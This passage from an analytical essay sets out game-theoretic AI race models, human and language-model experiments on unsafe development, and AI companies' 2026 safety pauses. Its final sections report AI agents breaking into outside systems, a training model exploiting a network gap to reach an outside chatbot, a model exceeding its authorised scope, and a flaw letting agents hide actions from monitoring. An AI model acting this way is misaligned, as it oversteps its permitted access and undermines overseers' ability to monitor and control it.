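In the worked example, a firm's proportional gain from its own progress does not depend on its rival's progress. The two bounds therefore coincide, and both firms stop exactly at the point shown in the table. Neither considers the harm it does to the other. Suppose a is 0.12 and each year of the rival's progress erodes a firm's profit at rate 0.04. When both advance together, profits grow at only 0.08, less than the hazard even at the start, so the pair would do best to stop at once. Stopping then would be worth 20 to each firm. Instead, they race for two years with a 20 percent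 risk of disaster, and each has an expected payoff of 18.9.

The bounds can also be far apart. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms compete for market share, and the firm with better technology wins a larger share. The next table applies their formulas with a hazard that starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at rate 0.4.

| Decisiveness | Lower bound | Upper bound | Risk of disaster at lower bound | Risk at upper bound |
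|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 44% | 78% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 36% | 94% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 31% | 98% |

Greater decisiveness raises the upper bound because each step forward takes more of the market from a rival at the same stage. The lower bound eventually falls because a firm far ahead of a rival stuck at the start already has nearly the whole market, so another step wins it little more.

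The parameters are only illustrative, but the table shows that the upper bound offers limited reassurance. Firms that see everything and always stop in finite time can still be almost certain to cause a disaster before they stop.

In every equilibrium, the firms either stop together at the upper bound or stop at different times, both before reaching it. Fudenberg and Koh compute an equilibrium in which one firm is designated to stop first. With the numbers in the table, the firms stop together when decisiveness is below about 1.8. Above that, the first firm stops early and lets the other take the lead, because this persuades the other to stop sooner too.

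### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. Return to the constant hazard of 0.10, with a = 0.06 and erosion of 0.04. Since 0.06 is less than 0.10, both firms would stop at once if they could see each other. For a firm that earns 1 a year at the start, the possible outcomes are worth:

- 20 if both stop now, which is 1/0.05;
- 7.7 if both race for ever, which is 1/(0.05 + 0.10 − 0.06 + 0.04);
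- 5.3 if it stops alone against a permanent racer, which is 1/(0.05 + 0.10 + 0.04).

A firm that stops alone gives up its growth while its profits shrink and the danger continues. So it wants to stop only if its rival will follow, as in the RAND game with a large shared loss. How soon the rival follows depends on the news.

| Average delay before the rival notices | Value of stopping first |
|---|---|
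| 1 month | 19.8 |
| 1 year | 17.6 |
| 5 years | 12.8 |
| 10 years | 10.3 |
| 50 years | 6.7 |

If stopping first is worth less than 7.7, racing for ever is an equilibrium. Neither firm will stop alone, and disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh's formula for the critical average delay, with r for the discount rate, h for the hazard and b for the erosion, is

(h − a + b)/(ra).

In this example, the threshold is about 27 years. If news arrives faster than that, development eventually stops in every equilibrium. With slower news, the firms can race forever, but they can also both stop immediately if each expects the other to.

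The critical delay of 27 years is a very long time for a company not to notice that its rival has stopped, especially as the race would end in disaster after 10 years on average. In the example in *Racing to Ruin*, the critical delay is 15 times as long as the average wait for disaster. Slow news alone is therefore an unconvincing explanation for a race to ruin, unless firms are very impatient. At a discount rate of 50 percent, the critical delay in the worked example falls to under three years.

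Firms can tolerate a longer delay when the hazard is higher or when erosion by the rival is stronger. Stronger erosion has this effect because it lowers the value of a permanent race more than it lowers the value of stopping first.

### Waiting for the other to go first

A race that stops in finite time can still last long enough to make disaster likely. At a hazard rate of 0.10 per year, a 30-year race would end in disaster 95 percent of the time.

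Delayed news also creates a new incentive to stop second. If news takes a year on average, a firm whose rival has just stopped can keep advancing until it finds out, which gives it a payoff of 19.3, compared with 17.6 for the firm that stopped first. The two can end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to stop.

Firms wait less when news arrives faster. If news takes a month on average, a firm gains only about 0.16 by going second instead of first. Waiting lowers both firms' payoffs by about 1.6 a year as long as both continue, so holding out for long isn't worthwhile.

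Fudenberg and Koh prove that when news is fast enough, the expected overshoot beyond the upper bound is at most of the same order as the average delay. This holds in every equilibrium, provided that each firm keeps being hurt by its rival's progress and the hazard does not grow without limit. In their worked example, the guarantee applies when the average delay is below about six and a half months. The expected overshoot is then up to a year when news takes a month, and up to two and a half months when news takes a week. These overshoots add at most about 10 and 2 percentage points to the risk of disaster. These are worst cases, since the firms could also stop together at the start.

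### Three regions of trust

So far each firm has known that its rival is rational, meaning that it responds to incentives. Fudenberg and Koh next let each firm suspect that its rival will keep developing whatever happens. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. They analyse this case with a constant hazard greater than a, so rational firms would want to stop immediately if they could stop together.

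Rational firms can end the race in two ways. They can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope the other follows when it finds out.

Two firms will stop together only if neither prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. When news arrives faster, a firm loses less by waiting, so stopping together requires more trust. A firm will stop first only if there is a good chance that its rival will follow soon enough. This requires less trust when news is faster, because the rival can follow sooner. The table gives the trust required for each in the worked example.

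| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 32% | 63% |
| 10 years | 37% | 48% |
| 5 years | 47% | 32% |
| 1 year | 77% | 20% |
| 1 month | 97% | 17% |

When trust is low, below both figures, no firm ever stops and disaster is certain in every equilibrium. When trust is medium, high enough for firms to stop together but not for one to stop first, rational firms may stop immediately or race for ever. This medium range exists only when news is slow, and in the example it disappears when the average delay falls below about seven and a half years. When trust is high enough for a firm to stop first, two rational firms may still hesitate, but it is never certain that they will race for ever.

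Fudenberg and Koh's limit on that hesitation uses the odds of rationality, which are the trust divided by one minus the trust. The probability that two rational firms race for ever is at most

(odds needed to stop first / actual odds)².

At 50 percent trust and a one-month delay, the limit is 4 percent. The firms could not agree to stop together, because each would rather wait about a month to check. At one-third trust and a five-year delay, the limit is 90 percent.

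Better monitoring can therefore make the outcome worse before it makes it better. With trust at one third and a 15-year delay, rational firms can stop together. If the delay falls to 10 years, every equilibrium is a race to ruin, because each firm would now wait for proof. If it falls to five years, stopping first becomes worthwhile. In the example in *Racing to Ruin*, the same sequence occurs with trust at only about 8 percent, so the table's trust levels shouldn't be generalized.

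Disaster is still possible when firms trust each other. If 90 percent of firms really are rational, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one of two firms never stops, and then disaster is certain whatever the other does. Monitoring can help rational firms coordinate, but in this model nothing stops a firm that ignores incentives.

### If danger comes from each firm separately

In the main model, two firms at the frontier are no more dangerous than one. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which each active firm can add to the hazard. The upper bound then depends on the hazard that a single active firm creates, because the last firm weighs that hazard when deciding whether to continue.

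This can reverse the outcome. If a is still 0.06 and the total hazard is still 0.10, but each firm causes half of it, a firm whose rival has stopped faces a hazard of 0.05 and never stops. Stopping first is worth 7.1 even if the rival sees it immediately, which is less than the 7.7 from racing, so good monitoring doesn't help. Both firms therefore race until disaster, whereas in the main model they would both have stopped at once.

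### If danger remains after everyone stops

The result also assumes that the hazard ends when both firms have stopped. This assumption fits a danger that arises from building more powerful systems, such as an AI that escapes control once it passes some unknown level, but it fits a danger from systems already in use much less well.

Fudenberg and Koh examine a version in which the hazard stays at its last level for ever. Stopping then avoids only further increases in danger. The new rule compares the growth in profit with

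(rate at which the hazard rises) / (discount rate + hazard).

With a constant hazard this is zero. Firms cannot escape the danger by stopping, so they never stop as long as development raises their profits at all.

The hazard that rises by 0.01 a year also no longer makes the stopping date change gradually with a. If the rival is again frozen and the firm earns 1 a year at the start, stopping at once is worth 6.7, because the hazard of 0.10 remains. Never stopping is worth 6.6 at a = 0.05 and 6.9 at a = 0.06. Stopping at any date in between is worse than at least one of these two choices, so the firm switches from stopping at once to never stopping when a reaches about 0.053. Each year of development adds the same amount to the hazard, but that amount matters less when the hazard is already high.

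Fudenberg and Koh exclude this case by assumption when they prove their bound for lingering danger. If the hazard instead starts at 0.10 and grows exponentially at 10 percent a year, their assumption holds, and a firm with a = 0.08 stops after about seven years. But a firm with a of 0.10 or more still never stops, so a rising hazard does not guarantee a gradual response.

### If firms can start again

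Fudenberg and Koh defend the assumption that stopping is irreversible by arguing that rebuilding teams, infrastructure and organisation may be too costly. This is plausible for a company that closes a research programme, but less so for one that halts development and keeps its staff and computers. The argument for the upper bound requires stopping to be permanent, because otherwise a firm that stopped after its rival did could find itself behind when development resumed.

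A few weeks later, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh dropped the assumption. Firms in their model can choose any speed from zero to full and change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily on its own, at a fraction g of a racing firm's speed. Technology is harmless within the current safety threshold, but beyond it creates a hazard that continues, even during a pause, until safety catches up.

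Two firms level with the threshold can race, or they can pace, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. When the hazard beyond the threshold is constant, the results depend on two cutoffs:

- below (1 − g)(a − b), firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, and racing is an equilibrium;
- between that and (1 − g)a, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
- above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

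These results concern strategies that depend only on the current state of the technology and of safety. Take a = 0.06 and b = 0.04 again, with safety advancing at half of full speed. The cutoffs are hazards of 1 and 3 percent a year. At a hazard of 2 percent, pacing is worth 25 to each firm and racing is worth 20, but a firm that expects its rival to race forever does best by racing too. So cooperation is still possible when restarts are allowed, though firms may still need to trust each other.

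This model also produces a jump between pausing and racing. Suppose two firms are level, face a 2 percent hazard, and have already passed the safety threshold. In the pacing equilibrium, if they are four years of full-speed work past the threshold, they pause for eight years until safety catches up. If they are five years past it, they race forever, because such a long wait would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. The hazard is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on how late the firms consider pausing.

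Firms still need to see what their rivals are doing, but here they need to see progress rather than whether a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a system internally and deploying it. Profits and danger arise only on deployment. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can build up a lead in secret, and its rival races once it finds out. By their formula, pacing can survive a lag of up to about 16 years at a hazard of 2 percent, but only about 15 months at 1.1 percent, just above the lower cutoff. Secrecy about internal systems is therefore most damaging when the danger is only just large enough to make restraint worthwhile. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing however long the lag is, but racing is also an equilibrium whenever there is a lag.

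## How people, language models and AI companies behave

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models calculate their best choice exactly, but real people may not. Two studies from the summer of 2026 ran the same race, first with people and then with language models. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July, Fernández Domingos and Han ran a paid online version of Han and colleagues' round-based race.

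### The rules of the experiment

Two players play rival companies. In each round, both choose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. The companies also earn income each round, 1 each if both are safe and 2 each if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that has moved further by the end wins a prize of 100, and the two split it if they tie.

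The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose the unsafe option. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that chose the unsafe option in half its rounds has a 30 percent risk. Players who tie for first place face the same risk, but a loser faces none and keeps its income.

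In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player whose rival is always safe can win the whole prize with a single unsafe round, at a 10 percent risk. Its expected payoff is 99, compared with 59 if it is always safe. Against a rival that is always unsafe, losing yields a higher payoff than winning. A player that starts safe and then copies its rival finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6, while the winner expects 11.8.

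Fernández Domingos and Han model how four rules would spread in a population: always safe, always unsafe, start safe then copy the rival, and start unsafe then copy the rival. When players strongly favour the rules that earn more, the model produces a jump. The predictions in this table come from a later reconstruction of the model in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

| Maximum risk | Payoff if both are always safe | Payoff if both are always unsafe | Predicted unsafe choices | People's unsafe choices |
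|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 1.9% | 56.4% |

### What people did

The researchers recruited 471 people, and 340 completed the experiment. The last column covers the 338 people in the main analysis, from the second round onwards.

People did not switch abruptly from unsafe to safe choices as the maximum risk rose. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, they chose the unsafe option more than half the time, although the model predicts that they would almost never do so. At 10 percent, they chose the safe option more than a third of the time, although two unsafe players would have earned slightly more than two safe ones.

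Participants hardly responded to the level of risk. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had committed to comparing the groups facing 60 and 90 percent risk, and they found no difference. They added a 10 percent group later, after people's behaviour had departed from the model. That group behaved unsafely about 8 percentage points more often, a difference that was barely statistically significant. However, 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other groups. Once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the effect of the risk level could easily be due to chance.

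The model can reproduce these figures if its players respond very weakly to payoffs. In the best-fitting version, a rule that earns 52 more than another (the gap between the two payoffs in the table's last row) beats it in 63 percent of comparisons, when chance would give 50. With that much noise, an abrupt change in the best choice looks gradual in the data. So a gradual response in an experiment like this does not show that partial precaution was best for anyone.

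At each risk level, individuals' shares of unsafe rounds covered nearly the whole range from never to always, so the averages do not come from two camps of always-safe and always-unsafe players. Mixing safe and unsafe rounds counts as partial precaution because the risk depends on the share of unsafe rounds. When Pham and colleagues sorted the same players by their patterns of play, half were aggressive starters who tended to match their rival's choices, and 39 percent were cautious starters. The groups overlapped a good deal, so these proportions are rough.

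### Did falling behind make people reckless?

A rival's last move predicted a player's next choice better than anything else in the main analysis. For a player who had just chosen safe and was level with its rival, the odds of choosing unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe rather than safe. A player who would otherwise have chosen unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time.

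Some of this may not be a response to the rival, because some pairs may be more unsafe than others throughout. The researchers' preplanned analysis allows for this possibility. In that analysis, the figure falls from 1.8 to 1.3, and chance could explain the lower figure.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safe, being a full step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. By contrast, players who had just chosen unsafe were estimated to be slightly more likely to do so again if they were ahead.

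Pham and colleagues point out a mechanical reason for this when they discuss language models. Unsafe rounds move a player ahead, so players who take many risks tend to be in the lead. An experiment would have to assign leads at random to separate this from the effect of falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan their tests of race position in advance, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. Their experiment does not establish that people take more risks when they fall behind, though people may well do so.

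### Language models in the same race

In August, Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the game: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played against a copy of itself. Before every choice, a program gave the model the round number, the maximum risk, and both players' progress and last moves. The program also kept score.

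Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 17 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 percent. People were near the middle, at 56 percent. The next table shows how often five of the models chose unsafe at each maximum risk, with ten races in each cell.

| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
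| 10% | 100% | 83.8% | 100% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 72.3% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 69.9% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models gradually became safer as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models showed no clear trend. Claude Opus 5 switched abruptly, choosing unsafe on almost every decision at 10 percent risk and on almost none at 90 percent, a pattern Pham and colleagues describe as a step function. Its unsafe rate averaged 33 percent over the first five rounds, so if the three risk levels had equal numbers of races, it must have chosen safe almost every time at 60 percent risk too.

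The switch therefore came somewhere between 10 and 60 percent, at a lower risk than the spreading-rules model predicts. Two other thresholds lie in that range. Above a maximum risk of 13 percent, two players who are always safe earn more than two who are always unsafe. Above 52 percent, a player that is always unsafe no longer gains against one that is always safe. Because nobody tested the levels between 10 and 60 percent, Opus 5's choices fit a switch at either threshold, or a steep but continuous change across the range.

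### How extreme the models were

Each model kept to a narrow range of behaviour. When Pham and colleagues matched the models' play to the patterns they had found among people, 99 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell in the cautious group, compared with less than 2 percent of the Gemini models' games. The researchers also trained a simple program to identify from the first five rounds whether the player was a person or a particular model. It correctly identified 97 percent of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's games but only 33 percent of the games played by people, because different people played like different models.

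This comparison is a little unfair because the human sample contained 340 different people, while each model's sample was the same model playing repeatedly. One person who played the game 60 times might also show a narrow range of choices. The finding still matters for anyone who wants to simulate an industry with copies of one model, since the copies would be far more alike than real decision-makers.

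A short instruction could also move a model from one extreme to the other. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive to the model in one of six ways, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Among the models they tested this way, switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured risk tolerance was almost unrelated to unsafe play. A model's rate of unsafe choices without such an instruction is therefore a weak guide to how it would behave in a real company, where somebody would give it instructions.

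### Three to five players

For larger races, Pham and colleagues used only the two OpenAI models, which chose unsafe this often:

| Number of players | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.7% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 84.0% | 21.9% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the number of rivals grew. GPT-5.4-nano was much less safe in these races than in its two-player races, but the two-player races used different payoffs and shorter prompts, so the extra rivals may not be the reason.

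Without any instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option less often when it was leading the race (20 percent of the time) than when it was last (33 percent). With bold instructions, it chose the unsafe option more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). This reversal is probably the mechanical effect again, since a model that takes many risks is usually in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost the same in every position.

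It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and the expected payoff only 17 percent. Its share of unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third, depending on the story used to present the same game. The larger models may do better, but until someone checks, an abrupt switch like Opus 5's could just as easily be a reaction to the words "90 percent" as the result of a calculation.

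### What neither experiment tests

In both studies, a setback hurts only the player who suffers it. A player can avoid it by finishing second, which is why starting safe and then copying the rival does so well when the risk is high. If the leader's setback also wiped out the follower's earnings, the follower in the earlier example would expect 1.7 instead of 16.6. People might be more careful in such a race because they could hurt somebody else, or less careful because holding back would no longer protect them.

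The stakes were also small. The prize of 100 was worth £2, and nobody could earn a bonus of more than £5. Each round offered two options, so a player could be moderately careful only by alternating between them.

A more basic limit is that both experiments vary the risk but keep the prize at 100, while the models in this field predict that precaution disappears as the prize grows. Raising the prize in this game would not test this prediction well, because a setback destroys the prize, so a larger prize increases a player's possible gain and loss in the same proportion. A better experiment would give both players a fixed sum that either player's risk-taking could destroy, raise the prize from one group to the next, and let players choose their level of precaution on a continuous scale.

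### What AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic changed its safety policy in February for a reason that could have come from a race model. The earlier policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops that commitment, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now separates the measures it expects to take whatever its rivals do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

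Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company's policy also includes commitments that apply only when Anthropic can be confident its competitors are doing the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

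People disagreed about how much had changed. Someone who had pushed for the new version pointed out in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic could always have revised the policy if other developers did not make similar commitments. A commenter on LessWrong replied that going from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a massive change. A promise to slow down unilaterally can slow rivals only if they believe it, and they had little reason to believe a promise that the company could revise if they raced. The old policy may therefore have restrained competitors less than its wording implied.

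OpenAI stopped some of its work twice. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Then OpenAI found early signs that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.) Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller runs and work on customer products continued.

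On September 20, a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and used it to consult an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reported that training resumed on October 1, after 11 days. OpenAI itself judged that the new protections were good enough.

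Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

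### Zero, a jump or trimming

In the models, zero precaution means giving up no speed, so safety work that causes no delay does not contradict the prediction. The pauses do contradict it, because they took time, and OpenAI writes that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". So the literal prediction is wrong for at least these two companies.

AI companies' levels of precaution may still be close to zero. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, or 7 percent of a year, even if we count them as stopping all work. That is less than 2 percent of the 51-month delay that full precaution would cause a laboratory in Gan's model. Gan's figures are illustrative, but the comparison shows how a pause that looks dramatic in the news could be very little precaution.

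A jump from no precaution to full precaution is hard to rule out from OpenAI's two pauses. Both followed bad news about danger, and every model in which precaution responds to danger predicts more of it after such news. In the linear race with a prize of 500, contestants jump from no precaution to full precaution when they raise their estimate of the risk without precaution from 20 to 30 percent. With diminishing returns, the same news raises their precaution from 0.38 to 0.58. If repairs then bring the estimate back to 20 percent, both changes reverse. In either case, an outsider would see a company slow down and then speed up again.

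The August pause was only partial, which looks more like trimming. OpenAI stopped its largest run and kept the smaller ones going, whereas a contestant in the linear race would have stopped everything or nothing. But the linear race may apply to each project separately. If every project either runs at full speed or stops, and some are more dangerous than others, the company as a whole will appear to take moderate precaution. The same problem arose in the two-option games, where it was hard to infer individual choices from an average.

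Anthropic's clause about a lead resembles the 2013 model, but in the model a leader's precaution rises smoothly with its lead, while the clause permits a pause only once the lead is significant. The clause also only states what the company would do. Anthropic's pause in August came after security incidents, so it does not show whether the company would give up a lead to prevent a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

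The policy is more like the rule of starting safe and copying the rival, which suggests that Anthropic sees the race as a problem of trust, like the RAND game with a large shared loss and unlike the linear race. People in the experiment also took some account of what their rival had just done.

### Private losses produce the same conduct

In most of the race models, a contestant takes precautions only to avoid its share of a loss that all contestants would bear. Companies have other reasons to be careful, because an accident can bring lawsuits, drive away customers and lead governments to impose new rules, and these consequences fall mainly on the company responsible.

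The linear race can include such a loss. If an accident also costs the contestant that caused it a private amount P, the prize at which contestants drop precaution becomes

h(D + P)/k.

With h = 0.2 and k = 0.5, this threshold is 400 whether the shared loss D is 1,000 and P is zero, or D is zero and P is 1,000. A company that worried only about catastrophe would therefore make the same choices as one that worried only about its legal costs.

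The incidents of 2026 gave OpenAI several self-interested reasons to slow down. Its agents had entered other companies' systems, and by October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Any of them might sue or complain to a regulator. A model that ignores the limits of its task would also be a poor product, so even a firm with no competitors might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

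A company's private losses can't exceed what it is worth, however many people its accident harms. If companies slow down today because they fear private losses, they may be no more careful with a technology that could kill everyone than with one that could bankrupt them. Their good conduct after small accidents would then be a poor guide to how they would behave in a race with a much larger prize and a much worse catastrophe.

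### Why precaution is so hard to measure

Precaution is the speed a company gives up, so measuring it requires knowing how fast the company would have gone otherwise. Outsiders can't observe that speed, and even the company's staff can only estimate it. A two-week pause in training may delay the company by two weeks if everything else depended on the training, or by almost nothing if the staff had other useful work to do.

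In one of the few published figures on this, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference it monitors (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it). The monitoring's share of the company's total computing power depends on how much work it monitors. It would be 5 percent if the monitored inference takes up a quarter of the total, and 1 percent if it takes up a twentieth.

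Anthropic instead reports its efforts as progress on a list of goals. In April, for example, it reported that it had launched a set of planned "moonshot" research projects. A launched project can't be converted into a percentage of computing power, so nobody can tell from these figures which company is more careful.

Spending is an imperfect measure even within one company, because it may not buy much protection. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, The Straits Times reported. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. In August, OpenAI's rules required staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss the most serious kind of alert within 30 minutes. In September, the monitoring system flagged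 the model's use of the outside chatbot within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it 3 minutes later, according to Exame. But an automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

Official danger levels have a different weakness. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, discusses how Anthropic's earlier policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed certain thresholds, because doing so would require expensive protections or even a pause. A researcher who used such declarations to measure danger would underestimate it most where precaution was most expensive, and might take a lack of precaution as a sign that there was no danger.

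Outside auditors, which the White House accord asks companies to use, could at least record delays and computing power in the same way at every company. To tell whether precaution changes gradually or suddenly as the prize grows, they would also need to observe it at several sizes of prize while the danger stayed the same. More capable models tend to raise both the prize and the danger, so a company that becomes more careful as its models improve may be responding to the greater danger despite the larger prize.
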